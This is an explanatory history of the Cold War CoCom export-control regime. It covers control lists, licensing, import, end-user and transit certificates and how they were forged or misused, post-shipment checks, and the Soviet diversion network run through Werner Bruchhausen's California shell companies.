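# CoCom export controls, how shell companies and false end-user certificates evaded them, and what this suggests for AI chips

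## What was CoCom, and how did it decide what could be sold?

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was an informal body through which the United States and its allies agreed which goods to withhold from communist states. It operated in Paris from 1950 to 1994. Its members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear materials and advanced industrial products, and their delegates met weekly to consider requests for exceptions. CoCom had no founding treaty and could not punish violations. Each government enforced the rules under its own law, and the quality of enforcement varied.

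### Why the embargo began, and who joined

The American part of the embargo grew out of a wartime measure. In 1940 Congress let the president restrict exports of military value, originally for two years, and then kept extending the power. By the 1949 renewal, the Soviet Union had become a likely military opponent. Congress also had Japan in mind, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a 1987 review of the American system. American firms had sold Japan technology and strategic materials almost until the fighting started, and speakers in the 1949 debates recalled that Japan had used those exports against Americans. The Export Control Act of 1949 carried the wartime powers over into peacetime. NATO strategy soon gave the controls a further purpose. The allies meant to offset larger Soviet forces with better weapons, so they needed to keep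 a technical lead.

American export controls could work on their own only while American firms had a near-monopoly on advanced technology, and industry in Western Europe and Japan was recovering. Officials from the United States, Britain and France therefore agreed on a common approach, then consulted other European governments, several of which doubted that the embargo was legal. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment (1979) dates the framework to November 1949 and doubts that the agreement was ever written down. The committee began work on 1 January 1950 with the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain joined in the mid-1980s and Australia later, bringing membership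 to the 17 that Galeev and Sastry count in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. The Heritage Foundation described the membership by then as Japan, Australia and every NATO state except Iceland. Neutral countries such as Sweden, Switzerland and Austria stayed outside.

American aid held CoCom together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of its total trade with Eastern Europe. The Battle Act of 1951 provided for cutting off aid to countries that exported restricted goods to communist states, but no president ever invoked its sanctions. By 1955 trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid, yet the allies stayed in CoCom. The West German and French governments didn't want to sell arms to the Soviet bloc, and the allies also had a commercial motive. *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), an article based on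 British archives, quotes an official who feared that without CoCom British firms would try to outbid foreign rivals for Eastern orders, and added that "we cannot assume that others would be as scrupulous as ourselves".

Yet the same governments would not turn the arrangement into a treaty. Ministers would have had to defend the embargo publicly in their national parliaments, and German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that some members, notably France, would refuse to acknowledge CoCom openly. *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc* (Kempe and Lachica, 1984), a Wall Street Journal article, reported that US officials pushed for treaty status in the early 1980s but dropped the idea after West European delegates warned that they could not get it through their parliaments. The article described a committee housed in an annex of the US embassy, with no plaque on the door, no entry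 in the Paris telephone directory and an annual budget of half a million dollars. Tony Benn, the British minister of technology, was similarly discreet in 1968. When a member of Parliament asked what the Americans had said about British computer sales to Eastern Europe, he replied that it would not be appropriate to reveal the position of individual countries (Hansard, 1968).

### The lists

CoCom kept three lists. The munitions list covered military equipment, and the atomic energy list covered fissionable materials, reactors and their parts. Delegates seldom argued over either. Most of their work concerned the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods, meaning products or know-how with both civilian and military uses, such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. According to the National Academies, members could add an item to this list if they all agreed and it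 met any of three criteria: it was used mainly to make or operate weapons, it contained unique know-how that would give significant direct help to weapons production, or communist states had a shortage of it that held back their military production and that they were unlikely to overcome within a reasonable time.

In the American view, computers met every criterion for control. According to a record of one CoCom discussion that the CIA later released, the US delegate argued that military users accounted for about two-thirds of American computers by value, that the Soviet Union had built only 400 digital machines against more than 4,000 in the United States, and that Western machines contained know-how that Soviet engineers lacked. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025), a history of the computer trade with China, dates the start of CoCom's computer controls to 1958. Ten years later, the argument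 about military use was weaker. In November 1968 the British delegate pointed out that both blocs now wanted computers for taking censuses and prospecting for minerals, and proposed easing the controls on machines not meant for weapons or space work. The American delegate refused, arguing that a buyer could still use a sophisticated machine to design warheads.

Members could sell some of the items on the industrial list. In the 1970s the list had three parts. Members embargoed items in the first part unless the committee made an exception, could sell those in the second up to a fixed quantity, and could sell those in the third if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale. By 1987 CoCom used a finer scale of controls, and a product's place on it depended on technical thresholds. Every member had to approve sales at the strictest level, while a government could approve sales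 at the least strict level alone and submit monthly statistics afterwards.

The main threshold for computers was the processing data rate, measured in bits per second. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974), President Nixon raised the limit for simplified American approval of sales to communist countries from 8 million to 32 million. He allowed sales of faster machines only case by case, for demonstrably peaceful uses. In 1984, CoCom raised its ceiling for large machines from 32 million to 48 million. Sales above that ceiling required the agreement of all 15 members, according to *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*.

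CoCom kept its lists secret, but several members published national lists that were virtually identical to them. The British list of 1966 filled 15 pages of fine print and had more than 240 industrial sub-categories. The American list marked the items that only the United States controlled, so anyone could work out the CoCom industrial list by removing them.

### From licence to decision

A firm that wanted to sell a listed computer to a communist country first applied to its own government for an export licence, which is permission to send a controlled item to a named buyer for a stated use. Officials considered the machine's specifications, whether the customer could get something similar outside CoCom, and the end user, meaning the person or body that would finally use the goods, as distinct from the buyer, shipper or reseller. They often asked for an end-user certificate, a signed statement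 of who would use the goods and for what, with a promise not to pass them on without permission. Governments refused some licences at this stage. Time magazine reported that President Carter's administration refused one for a Cyber 76, a powerful American computer that the Soviet Union wanted.

If the machine fell under the full embargo and the government favoured the sale, the government sent Paris an exception request, which asked the other members to permit that one transaction. Delegates considered these requests once a week. Every government reviewed every case, and a single objection could block it. The rules allowed 18 days for a decision, followed by an automatic two-week extension and further weeks if the requesting country was willing to wait.

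Real cases could differ greatly from that timetable. Gong traces one of them, the sale of a Cyber 172 computer to China, from start to finish. In February 1974 the French subsidiary of Control Data, an American computer maker, joined a French oil-survey company in offering China the machine to process seismic data in the search for offshore oil. Six months of bargaining produced a contract worth $6.7 million. France would have to ask CoCom for an exception, and the United States could object in Paris like any other member. The United States could also block the sale separately, because it claimed control over the re-export of American goods from one foreign country to another. So in May 1975 the French subsidiary applied, through its parent company, for an American licence.

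American officials neither granted nor refused the request. In October 1975 the CIA reported that Chinese-built computers were only as effective as American ones of ten years earlier, and that the Chinese would not accept on-site inspections. From then on the argument was about safeguards. Instead of a formal end-user statement, the State Department settled for a letter from the Chinese importer containing most of the same information. In March 1976 the Commerce Department asked for limits on the use of the seismic data centre for at least three years, which the importer was never going to accept. Control Data offered instead to keep a technician on site for eighteen months. The Chinese agreed in principle, but would not give the technician unrestricted access to the computer.

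On 20 October 1976 the Commerce Department approved the sale and the American delegate withdrew the objection in Paris. The machine reached China in September 1979, more than five years after the first offer. The Americans obtained only a letter and a visitor with restricted access, which was less than they required of the Soviet Union at the time.

A government that lost in the committee could also appeal at a higher level. In 1970 the United States vetoed the sale of two British 1906A computers, made by International Computers Limited, to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov, citing their American components. The prime minister, Edward Heath, appealed to Nixon in person, arguing that such a sale mattered far more to the smaller British economy than to the American one. On 2 July 1971 Heath told Parliament that the Americans had withdrawn their objection to the sale, worth over £5 million,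 and that the contract would confine the machines to peaceful purposes (Hansard (1971)). He did not mention a condition described in *Swimming with the coelacanth*, which says the Americans expected Britain in return to support "tight controls" on computers when CoCom next revised its lists.

CoCom rarely refused exception requests outright. The Office of Technology Assessment counted 1,380 exception cases in 1974, of which CoCom turned down 12. In 1977 CoCom turned down 31 of 1,087, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. These counts don't show that CoCom was lenient, because they leave out most of the ways a sale could fail.

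At the time of the count, 176 of the 1977 cases were still pending, and applicants had withdrawn another 44. Governments also kept awkward cases away from the committee, either by settling them among ministers or by deciding for themselves that no request was necessary. Delay could also have the same effect as a refusal. A draft report by a US presidential task force found that CoCom approval added an average of 40 days to most American export cases, and congressional auditors found that the United States delayed other members' requests more often, and for longer, than any other member did. A member could go ahead despite a refusal by declaring a national interest, but one State Department official estimated that this happened about 12 times in 30 years.

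### How the embargo changed

China at first faced harsher rules than the Soviet Union. During the Korean War the members set up a separate China Committee, ChinCom, to run a stricter embargo on China and North Korea. Galeev and Sastry describe ChinCom as a punishment for Chinese intervention in Korea, whereas CoCom itself was meant for a long competition with another superpower. Members dropped this "China differential" in 1957 and ChinCom stopped working, although they did not formally abolish it until January 1972. A second differential began at the end of the 1960s, when CoCom simplified the licensing of 42 items for the Soviet Union and halted it for China. By March 1975 it applied only to computers. Ten years later the members favored China instead, letting governments sell it certain equipment in 27 categories without asking the committee first.

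The main embargo list grew during the Korean War and then shrank. It had 86 entries in November 1949, 285 in January 1952, 170 in August 1954 and 118 in July 1958. In 1976 it had 149. These counts are only a rough guide to how much trade the embargo stopped, because researchers pieced them together from published national lists and private interviews, and a single entry can cover anything from a desktop machine to a supercomputer.

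During détente, the easing of East–West relations around 1970, trade grew through exceptions to the controls. CoCom approved exceptions worth $11 million in 1967 and $214 million in 1977, not adjusted for inflation. Computers made up more than half of the 1977 total. By then the United States, reputedly the strictest member, was making nearly half the requests, because its firms led the world in computers and had the most sales that needed exceptions.

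In 1976 a panel led by an executive of the electronics firm Texas Instruments gave the US Defense Department what became known as the Bucy report. It argued that the controls should protect know-how more than products. "Technology is not science and it is not products," the panel wrote, using the word to mean the specific knowledge needed to design and manufacture something. A country that learns to make computers can equip an army with them, which it cannot do by buying just one. The idea had precedents. The British list of 1966 had warned manufacturers in bold type against revealing know-how to visitors from communist countries, and Nixon's 1974 decision had freed more finished computers from control while still restricting the means of producing them.

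The report added a general principle, which the Defense Department turned into a list of critical technologies in about fifteen broad areas. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) points out a problem with this approach. Officials could at least try to tell a civilian buyer of a finished product from a military one, but manufacturing knowledge serves both, so the controls spread. The allies were unenthusiastic. British officials showed little support for the approach, and OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983) found that the effort to get other governments to adopt the list was moving very slowly.

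After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, CoCom stopped granting exceptions to the full embargo for the Soviet Union but continued granting them for Eastern Europe. In 1984 it added electronics-grade silicon, printed circuit boards, some robotics and large floating dry docks to the lists, but lifted controls on most of the simple personal computers then sold in ordinary shops.

The United States agreed to a broad relaxation of the controls in 1990, and CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 participating countries, including Russia, and is not aimed at any particular country. The participants keep a common control list and exchange information about exports, but each decides for itself whether to approve a sale, and no member can veto another's sales.

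### Joint rules, separate enforcement

A decision made in Paris had no legal force until a government wrote it into its own regulations. After the 1984 agreement on computers, members still had to enact matching export rules at home, as *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc* noted. Only national authorities could investigate or prosecute a firm, and they did so very differently. By 1987 an American exporter who knowingly broke the rules risked ten years in prison, and a company risked a fine of $1 million or five times the value of the goods, whichever was greater. A British firm whose materials for naval diesel engines had turned up in China in 1959 paid £3,000 plus costs. The three decades between them explain some of that gap. Enforcement could also be disjointed within a single government. In 1953 an official at the Board of Trade, which wrote the British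 rules, complained to the customs service about learning of a prosecution from the newspapers.

Members' rules also varied. Some restricted technical knowledge in any form, while others restricted it only in tangible form, such as on paper. They asked for different assurances from buyers in countries outside CoCom, and only the United States controlled re-exports. American executives were convinced that their French, German and Japanese competitors got round the embargo, while French officials accused the British, as well as American firms with European subsidiaries, of doing the same. The Office of Technology Assessment found the American charges mostly anecdotal, but it reported one often-cited sale, of French semiconductor technology to Poland, that American controls would have prevented.

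Buyers whom the committee would have refused could exploit these differences. Diversion means moving controlled goods to a buyer or country that the licence or sale did not allow. The simplest method is to smuggle the goods out without a licence. The less obvious method is transshipment, which means moving goods through an intermediate country. Traders do this legally every day, but it can also hide where the goods are going. According to the National Academies' *Glossary*, each leg of the journey has its own documents, so the early papers leave out the final destination and the later ones leave out the country of origin.

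The name on those papers often belonged to a shell company, which has little or no business of its own and exists to hide the real buyer. A front company also buys for a hidden customer, but it is harder to spot because it does trade. Either could look like an ordinary end user to a licensing officer in another country. The officer could ask the importer's government to vouch for the purchase with an import certificate, but then depended on how carefully that government had checked.

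## What did an import or end-user certificate prove, and how could it be false?

An import certificate proved that an importer had promised its own government to import certain goods and not re-export them without permission. A delivery verification proved that the goods had arrived. Neither document proved who would use them. An end-user certificate named a user and a purpose, but a licensing officer had to rely on the signer's word unless someone checked in person.

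### The import certificate and the delivery verification

In CoCom's first two years, members mostly assumed that each exporting country could check its own exporters and their foreign customers. They later involved the importing country through a pair of documents, known together as IC/DV. The CFEP Drafting Group's *U.S. Policies on Enforcement of Controls* (1955), a confidential draft study by American officials reviewing trade controls, dates this change to early 1951, but a CoCom chairman later gave the year as 1952.

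The importer filled in a form describing the goods and promised its government not to divert or re-export them without approval. A government office validated the form. The importer then sent it to the foreign exporter, who attached it to its export licence application. The exporting country's licensing officers checked the form before deciding. When the goods arrived, the importing country's customs service certified a second form, the delivery verification. The importer sent this to the exporter, who passed it to the licensing office.

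The American rules for importers show how much the promise covered. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 748*, a later version of the procedure, the certificate must reach the foreign government within six months. The importer must report any change of plan and return the certificate if the deal falls through. The delivery verification has to describe the goods in the same terms as the certificate. (The bureau, BIS for short, is the US Commerce Department agency that runs controls on dual-use exports.)

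The certificate let the exporting government rely on authorities who had power over the buyer. A Belgian official had little power over a dealer in Copenhagen, for example, but the certificate meant that the Danish authorities, who did have that power, knew about the goods and held the dealer's written promise.

The import certificate contained no statement from the person who would actually use the goods. *Proposed Revisions to the Support Document Requirements of the Export Administration Regulations* (2014), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave this as a reason for abandoning the certificate, and added that a delivery verification gave less assurance than an inspection before or after shipment. One firm or trade body objected that the importing government took responsibility for any later export. BIS replied in the Federal Register (2015) that the certificate only notified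 that government of a planned import, and stopped requiring either document for American export licences. By then many countries no longer asked for them, so part of the criticism was about a system in decline, but the missing statement of end use was a gap in the form itself. Some governments still find the documents useful. Singapore Customs' *Import and Export of Goods Covered under Import Certificate and Delivery Verification* describes a procedure that Singapore has run since 1955.

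Officials also had to match each verification to its import certificate, which could be difficult because customs posts described goods in the terms of the customs tariff, while import certificates used those of the CoCom lists. The German delegate complained about this mismatch in November 1958, according to CoCom's *A Meeting of the Sub-Committee on Export Controls 18th-20th November 1958* (1959), the chairman's record of a meeting on enforcement. The Danes had begun checking each verification against its certificate. American officials had copied a hundred verifications issued in New York and found a few technical irregularities. Britain added invoice numbers, but the chairman didn't want this to become standard practice because members had agreed at the outset to burden business as little as possible.

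Some certificates didn't state a quantity. The United States accepted certificates from other members that covered unlimited imports for six months, as CoCom's *Coordinating Committee Memorandum from the United States Delegation on the IC/DV Procedure* (1959) explains. American licensing officers kept a running account for each one, and an exporter reusing one had to cite the original case and certify that enough of the balance remained. The American delegation saw no danger in this. The enforcement subcommittee favoured wider use of such certificates, but only for regular trade between firms that their governments trusted completely. That condition mattered because an open-ended certificate gave officials less chance to notice a firm ordering more than it could use.

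### The transit authorization certificate

IC/DV covered the two ends of a journey. In January 1955 CoCom added the transit authorization certificate, or TAC, to cover transit between them. It applied to munitions, atomic energy items and goods under the full industrial embargo. When such goods from one member country passed through another on the way to the Soviet bloc or China, customs officers in the transit country were to stop them unless a TAC accompanied them. The government of the country of origin issued the TAC, which proved that the government knew about the communist destination and had agreed to it.

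Members had discussed the transit scheme for a year and a half alongside transaction controls, according to MDAC's *Transaction Controls* (1954), a fact sheet from the office that chaired the American government's group on diversion. These controls barred a country's residents from arranging deliveries of embargoed goods from abroad to the bloc. The Dutch refused to adopt the transit scheme until Britain accepted transaction controls on its traders.

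The TAC helped officials mainly when it was missing. Members permitted few sales of embargoed goods to the bloc and issued only 64 certificates to their exporters in 1957, so a cargo that arrived at a port with papers for East Germany and no certificate was suspicious. Forging a certificate was of little use, because a trader could avoid needing one by naming a Western destination and changing the instructions later. The German delegate described one attempted diversion that the scheme had stopped, but warned that whenever officials held up a consignment, its owners redirected it to another country.

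Traders could also evade the controls by rail. In a case that members examined in 1958, a trader exported borax, a boron mineral, from West Germany to Switzerland. The borax entered Switzerland only in transit, then came back through West Germany as transit goods bound for the Soviet zone. When the American delegate asked how this was possible, the German delegate answered that the TAC scheme applied only when a journey was broken, and that this borax had stayed in a sealed railway wagon throughout. German officials could stop such goods only if they recognised them as an original German export. They noted the numbers of wagons carrying certain strategic materials, which helped with German wagons but not with "Europ" wagons.

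The scheme also depended on countries outside CoCom. Argentina did not take part, so the TAC procedure could not catch shipments of Argentine borax. The French delegate thought control would be much easier if Austria and the Swiss free zones applied the scheme. In 1955 the Americans complained that several members interpreted the scheme too narrowly. By 1958 the chairman reported less fraudulent traffic than before and saw no need for changes, but he gave no figures for the traffic.

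### End-user certificates from outside the system

For sales to countries that did not issue import certificates, licensing officers relied more on end-user certificates. The wording of these certificates could matter a great deal, as it did for Yugoslavia, a communist country outside the Soviet bloc. In late 1957 American officials saw signs that two shipments of American borax meant for Yugoslavia had gone on to the bloc. CoCom's *Coordinating Committee Memorandum from the United States Delegation on Yugoslav Trade Controls* (1960) describes the months of negotiation that followed.

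The English version of the Yugoslav certificate contained a promise that the goods "will not be reexported without end-use certificate". Read literally, this let an importer re-export the goods if another certificate went with them. The German version was stricter. The Yugoslavs insisted that they had always enforced the same rule in every language, but they agreed to cross out the last three words and have the issuing official initial the deletion. They also agreed to confirm deliveries on request.

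Yugoslavia would not send the United States duplicate copies of the certificates. The Chamber of Foreign Commerce, which issued them, printed them on watermarked paper and considered them hard to copy or alter. The chamber also agreed to inspect goods when asked, so the same office that had vouched for a buyer would also check on it. American officials therefore also compared each order with what the Yugoslav economy could plausibly need.

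### Three kinds of falsehood

A certificate could mislead a licensing officer in three ways. Someone could forge or alter it, an importer could get a genuine one by lying about its plans, or an importer could make an honest promise and break it after the goods arrived.

Sending copies directly between governments mainly guarded against forgery. At first the certificate reached the licensing officer through the importer and the exporter, who both had a reason to tamper with it. The signature was also hard to check. Nineteen American field offices could issue import certificates, and the American authorities relied more on the seal, which was harder to forge. Once the importing government also sent a copy to the exporting government, an officer could compare the two and detect a forged certificate, which had no official copy, or an altered one, which differed from its copy.

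The same comparison did not reveal false promises. If a front company told its government that it was importing bearings for a local factory, the government would validate the form and send an accurate copy of the false statement. Werner Bruchhausen's false assurances to American suppliers and Toshiba Machine's false application for a Japanese export licence were frauds of the same general kind, in which a genuine document contained a false statement.

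The German delegate described a subtler version in 1958. An importer obtains a certificate for a real purchase, then uses it for a second purchase of the same quantity of the same goods in the same country, intending to send them elsewhere. The certificate is authentic and matches its copy, but it belongs to a different transaction. No delivery verification arrives, but the goods are gone by the time anyone notices. The chairman thought this was a minor problem between member countries, which could easily trace an unused certificate, but he acknowledged that traders had sometimes misused such certificates in non-member countries.

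A delivery verification gave some protection against a broken promise because it exposed goods that never reached the importing country, but it did not guard against re-export after arrival. Discussing a diversion of tantalum, molybdenum and nickel alloy wire, the German delegate said that proof of arrival did not necessarily mean anyone would use the metal locally.

An invented example shows the order of the paperwork. In 1959 a Belgian refiner sells ten tons of cobalt, an embargoed metal, to a dealer in Copenhagen, and the cargo travels through Hamburg.

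| Stage | If everyone is honest | Where a falsehood can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Import certificate | The dealer promises the Danish authorities to import the cobalt and not to re-export it without permission. They validate the form and send a copy to Brussels. | **Forgery:** the dealer prints a certificate and never contacts the authorities. **False statement:** the dealer is already buying for an East German customer, and gets a genuine certificate by hiding this. |
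| Export licence | The refiner attaches the certificate to its application. Belgian officials compare it with their copy and grant a licence. | **False statement:** the refiner misdescribes the metal or the sale in its own application. At this stage the copy exposes a forged import certificate, but not a genuine one that rests on a lie. |
| Transit through Hamburg | The papers name Copenhagen, so the cargo needs no TAC. | **Forgery:** a forwarding agent redirects the cargo to East Germany with a forged Belgian TAC. **False statement:** the agent names Vienna as the new destination, and the scheme requires no TAC. |
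| Delivery verification | Danish customs certifies that the cobalt has arrived. The dealer and refiner pass the paper back to Brussels. | **Forgery:** someone who diverted the cobalt at Hamburg forges the verification. Without one, Brussels learns that the cobalt is missing, but only after the event. |
| After delivery | The dealer sells the cobalt to a Danish toolmaker, who uses it. | **Broken promise:** the dealer meant to keep the cobalt in Denmark, but accepts a better offer and smuggles it east. |

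In the last case, the Belgian file looks the same as it would after an honest sale. Only the Danish authorities could discover the breach, by monitoring Denmark's exports or visiting the toolmaker.

### Had the members ended forgery by 1955?

The 1955 study described the exchange of copies as the most notable improvement to IC/DV. The CFEP Drafting Group wrote that this and other changes "appear to have substantially eliminated forgery of IC's and other fraudulent devices". Its assessment is dated 20 June 1955, about four years after the system began.

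There are good reasons to read the study's claim narrowly. The study was a revised draft that used the word "appear" and gave no count of forgeries before or after the change. It described import certificates, which CoCom members used with each other and only some other countries had adopted. Its phrase about other fraudulent devices also went further than an exchange of copies could justify, as the German example of the reused certificate shows.

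Later evidence fits the narrow reading. French officials made widespread spot checks before the November 1958 meeting and found that an import had followed every certificate they checked. A special American check found one possible irregularity. Every delegation that answered a questionnaire on the TAC scheme reported seeing no forged certificates, although Greece, Portugal and Turkey had not replied. But the American delegate warned at the same meeting that forgery and bribery might increase, because a shorter and more precise embargo list would push traders towards more sophisticated methods.

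Forgery still occurred outside the membership. The 1960 memorandum on Yugoslavia mentions an apparently forged end-user certificate for 10,000 tons of Turkish boracite, another boron mineral. The certificate was from a country that had refused to supply duplicates. Duplicates are good at exposing this kind of fraud, but one case cannot prove that they would have prevented it.

Members could also have closed part of this gap. In 1958 they all agreed that a member issuing an import certificate for goods from a non-member country should send a copy to that country's licensing office. Belgium and Germany did so only for certain countries, and the other delegations had to check what their own countries did.

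### Copper, watch lists and evidence

According to the study, American analysts had concluded that about 80,000 tons of embargoed forms of copper reached the Soviet bloc in 1951 despite CoCom's controls. The drafting group gave no range for this estimate and did not explain how the analysts had reached it. According to the CIA's *The Pattern of Soviet Bloc-Free World Trade Since 1948*, the secrecy of clandestine trade made firm totals impossible, but substantial amounts of controlled goods were getting through.

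According to the CIA, CoCom had limited the quantity of copper that members could sell to the bloc since August 1950, but embargoed it only in April 1951. Members introduced import certificates also in 1951. The estimate therefore shows how large diversion could be when the paper controls were new, but not how well they worked once governments were exchanging copies. The study gave no comparable figure for a later year.

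A certificate is easier to judge if the officer knows something about the firm behind it. American agencies kept confidential lists of people and companies they suspected of illegal trade, and used them to screen licence applications. CoCom never accepted a shared list of this kind, except to identify communist-controlled firms in Austria. A trader caught by one government could therefore apply to another whose officials had never heard of him. In 1958 the enforcement subcommittee recommended that documents about illegal shipments name the countries involved, but not individual firms. Members were discussing suspects more by then, and the American delegate urged the others to study one group that could move its business from country to country.

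The drafting group thought the bloc could always find experienced professional traders to buy for it. Enforcement officials were often less well equipped. Some couldn't tell a controlled product from an uncontrolled one by its technical description, some worked in understaffed offices, and some risked being sued for libel or slander.

American investigators rarely obtained evidence in the form a criminal court required, so the Commerce Department relied increasingly on administrative proceedings, which could end in an order suspending a firm's right to trade in American exports. It had opened about 200 cases since the start of the Cold War, around a third of them against foreigners, and had suspended well over 500 people and firms. These orders had limited reach. The United States suspended one Dutch firm over borax, and the Dutch authorities reportedly also acted against it, but it was still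 shipping borax to the bloc in July 1958.

The drafting group thought that the United States could probably obtain only procedural changes, given the attitudes of foreign governments.

### Checking the goods after delivery

Trade statistics sometimes revealed what certificates had hidden. Italy changed its licensing procedure for Sweden and Finland after a comparison showed that its records of strategic exports to Sweden did not match Sweden's records of imports from Italy. But statistics could not show who was using a particular machine, so an official had to visit to find out. The 1955 study described such checks as especially important in non-member countries where traders often transshipped goods.

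The best figures on these visits were published a decade after CoCom closed. *Export Controls* (2004), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined the Commerce Department's checks on dual-use goods after shipment. In fiscal years 2000 to 2002, the department approved 7,680 licences for what GAO called countries of concern, including China, India, Israel and Russia, and completed 428 checks, equal to about 6 percent of the licences. The share of licensed sales it checked was slightly lower, because some checks were on goods that had not needed a licence.

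Inspectors rated 82 percent of the checks favourable. The department chose cases by risk and aimed most checks at especially sensitive technologies, so the share of honest buyers overall may have been different. In 62 of the favourable checks, about one in six, no inspector had seen the goods. GAO also found that 104 of the 428 checks took place at the importer's office instead of the end user's, and that inspectors rated 57 of those favourable.

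For example, in January 2003 inspectors visited a company in Russia that had imported thermal imaging cameras for demonstrations around the country. All but one of the cameras were elsewhere, but the inspectors accepted the company's account and recorded a favourable result. Despite the visit, they relied on the buyer's word, just as a licensing officer does with a certificate.

Even an inspector who saw the equipment might not know whether the buyer was keeping the promise. Of the 26 inspectors who answered GAO's survey, more than three-quarters had received no training in electronics, telecommunications or several other technologies that together accounted for 89 percent of the checks. Only 5 of the 25 companies GAO visited had a copy of the licence conditions. Some Indian managers thought "conditions" meant the terms of the sale, and one company produced its sales contract when GAO asked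 to see the licence conditions. China also limited the number of checks each year.

The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendations on training and written conditions but argued that GAO had exaggerated the role of these on-site checks in enforcing licences. GAO replied that the department had itself called them the first line of defence, in its guidance, once goods had left the country. An unfavourable check put a company on the department's confidential watch list, but the company could still obtain licences. Officials told GAO that none of their closed enforcement cases had begun with one of these checks.

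## How did shell companies get Western equipment to the Soviet bloc?

Shell companies split one forbidden export into several sales that each looked ordinary. In a typical case, one company in the United States bought the equipment, supposedly for use there, a second shipped it to Western Europe under a false description, and a third sent it on to the East. The manufacturer, the freight forwarder and the customs officer usually dealt with only one of these companies and didn't know about the others.

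### The customer in Moscow

The Soviet Union ran two programmes to acquire Western technology, according to *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a white paper from the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. In the first, the Military-Industrial Commission, or VPK, listed the technology that weapons makers wanted and paid for its collection, mostly seeking documents and single machines that engineers could copy. The second, the trade diversion programme, bought production and test equipment in quantity for Soviet factories to use immediately. This programme needed companies because equipment such as a furnace could not be carried out in a spy's briefcase like a document and had to travel as freight, with an invoice and a named recipient.

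In one year in the early 1970s, Soviet buyers illegally obtained 30 crystal pullers, which grow the silicon crystals that manufacturers slice into wafers for chips. They also obtained 99 diffusion furnaces, which add traces of other elements to the silicon, and ten mask aligners, which position the circuit pattern on the wafer. The following year they obtained another 24 pullers and 64 furnaces. Nearly half of the diversions that Western governments detected involved computers or chip-making equipment. Before 1980, the Soviet Union also legally bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon. Once Western governments restricted these sales, it turned to diverters.

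The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services ran the programme together. A ministry office called GITU seems to have done most of the management. Its staff, largely intelligence officers, grew from about 12 people in 1970 to about 70 in 1983. The Defense Department thought the programme was probably more loosely organised than the VPK's. It didn't know whether the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, handled more diversions than the KGB by design or only because it held more of the trade posts. The department was arguing for stricter controls, and it published little of the evidence behind its counts.

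### Diverters-for-hire

Independent Western traders, whom the department called diverters-for-hire, did much of the buying. They worked for a negotiated fee or a commission, usually a percentage of the purchase price. Some volunteered, while Soviet officials spotted others in the high-technology trade and checked their contacts and experience, sometimes only superficially. The most important qualification was the ability to deliver on schedule, at close to the agreed price, without causing trouble for the customer.

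Soviet officials and the diverter usually agreed terms in Moscow or hid the deal behind legitimate business, and then had little contact. The diverter set up the front organisations, found and bought the equipment, and arranged storage and shipping. Sometimes he also installed and tested it. The Soviets generally paid by letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the seller. They paid well, though not outrageously, and he could ask for more if the job became riskier.

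Such a trader was not a recruited agent, and it made little difference to him whether he was dealing with a trade official or a GRU officer. The arrangement protected Soviet officials abroad, who had little to do with the deal once it was agreed. It also gave Western counterintelligence little to watch, and the Defense Department thought that customs and trade enforcement might do more against these traders. US officials had identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part in diversions, and they suspected that many others had closed after a few deals, before anyone noticed them.

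### Bruchhausen's companies in California

Werner Bruchhausen, a West German electronics engineer, set up four companies in southern California on 23 October 1974, all at one address in Marina del Rey, and later added eight more. According to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Who Sent U.S. Gear to Soviets Convicted*, he ran his California companies from a mansion outside Munich. He left their daily management to Anatoli Maluta, a Russian-born American, and Maluta's assistant, Sabina Tittel.

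The most detailed account of the network is a staff summary in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' hearing record, *Transfer of United States High Technology to the Soviet Union* (1982). By the staff's count, between 1977 and 1980 the group bought more than $10.5 million of electronic equipment and sent over 300 shipments of controlled goods to West Germany or the Soviet bloc without proper licences. The staff cited Lara Baker, a computer scientist at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, who concluded that the purchases followed a precise Soviet shopping list for a semiconductor plant.

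A Soviet-bloc state buyer would approach one of the group's West German firms, which passed the request to California by telex or telephone. The Germans feared that someone was listening to their calls, so they avoided naming communist customers. One firm used the code 7200 for its Bulgarian orders. In August 1979 another firm, Techma of Düsseldorf, signed a $1.5 million contract with a Soviet purchasing agency for a Fairchild/Xincom memory tester, a machine that checks memory chips. The price included delivery to Moscow. That month Maluta ordered eight Xincom systems from Fairchild for a little over $1.3 million. If the Moscow contract covered only one machine, as the staff summary states, Techma charged about nine times Maluta's price per system, although the models and accessories may have differed.

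Maluta bought as a domestic customer, so the manufacturer did not have to apply for an export licence. He told Fairchild that his company made perimeter protection systems for air forces, atomic energy plants and high-technology factories, and that the testers were for its own use in Arizona or the San Fernando Valley. Secrecy was plausible for a security company, and Maluta refused to let Fairchild's staff onto the premises to install or repair anything. Marsha Maynard, who kept some of the books, later told investigators that she had instructions to tell any supplier who asked that the goods were going to Arizona. Maluta and Tittel had both admitted to her that the Arizona plant did not exist.

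Some manufacturers asked for written assurances anyway. In December 1978 Tittel certified to Fairchild that her company would follow Commerce Department rules if it ever resold the equipment. Watkins-Johnson, which made radio receivers for surveillance, went further and required a certificate that its goods would stay in the United States. These were promises from one company to another and had not been validated by a foreign government, as an import certificate would have been.

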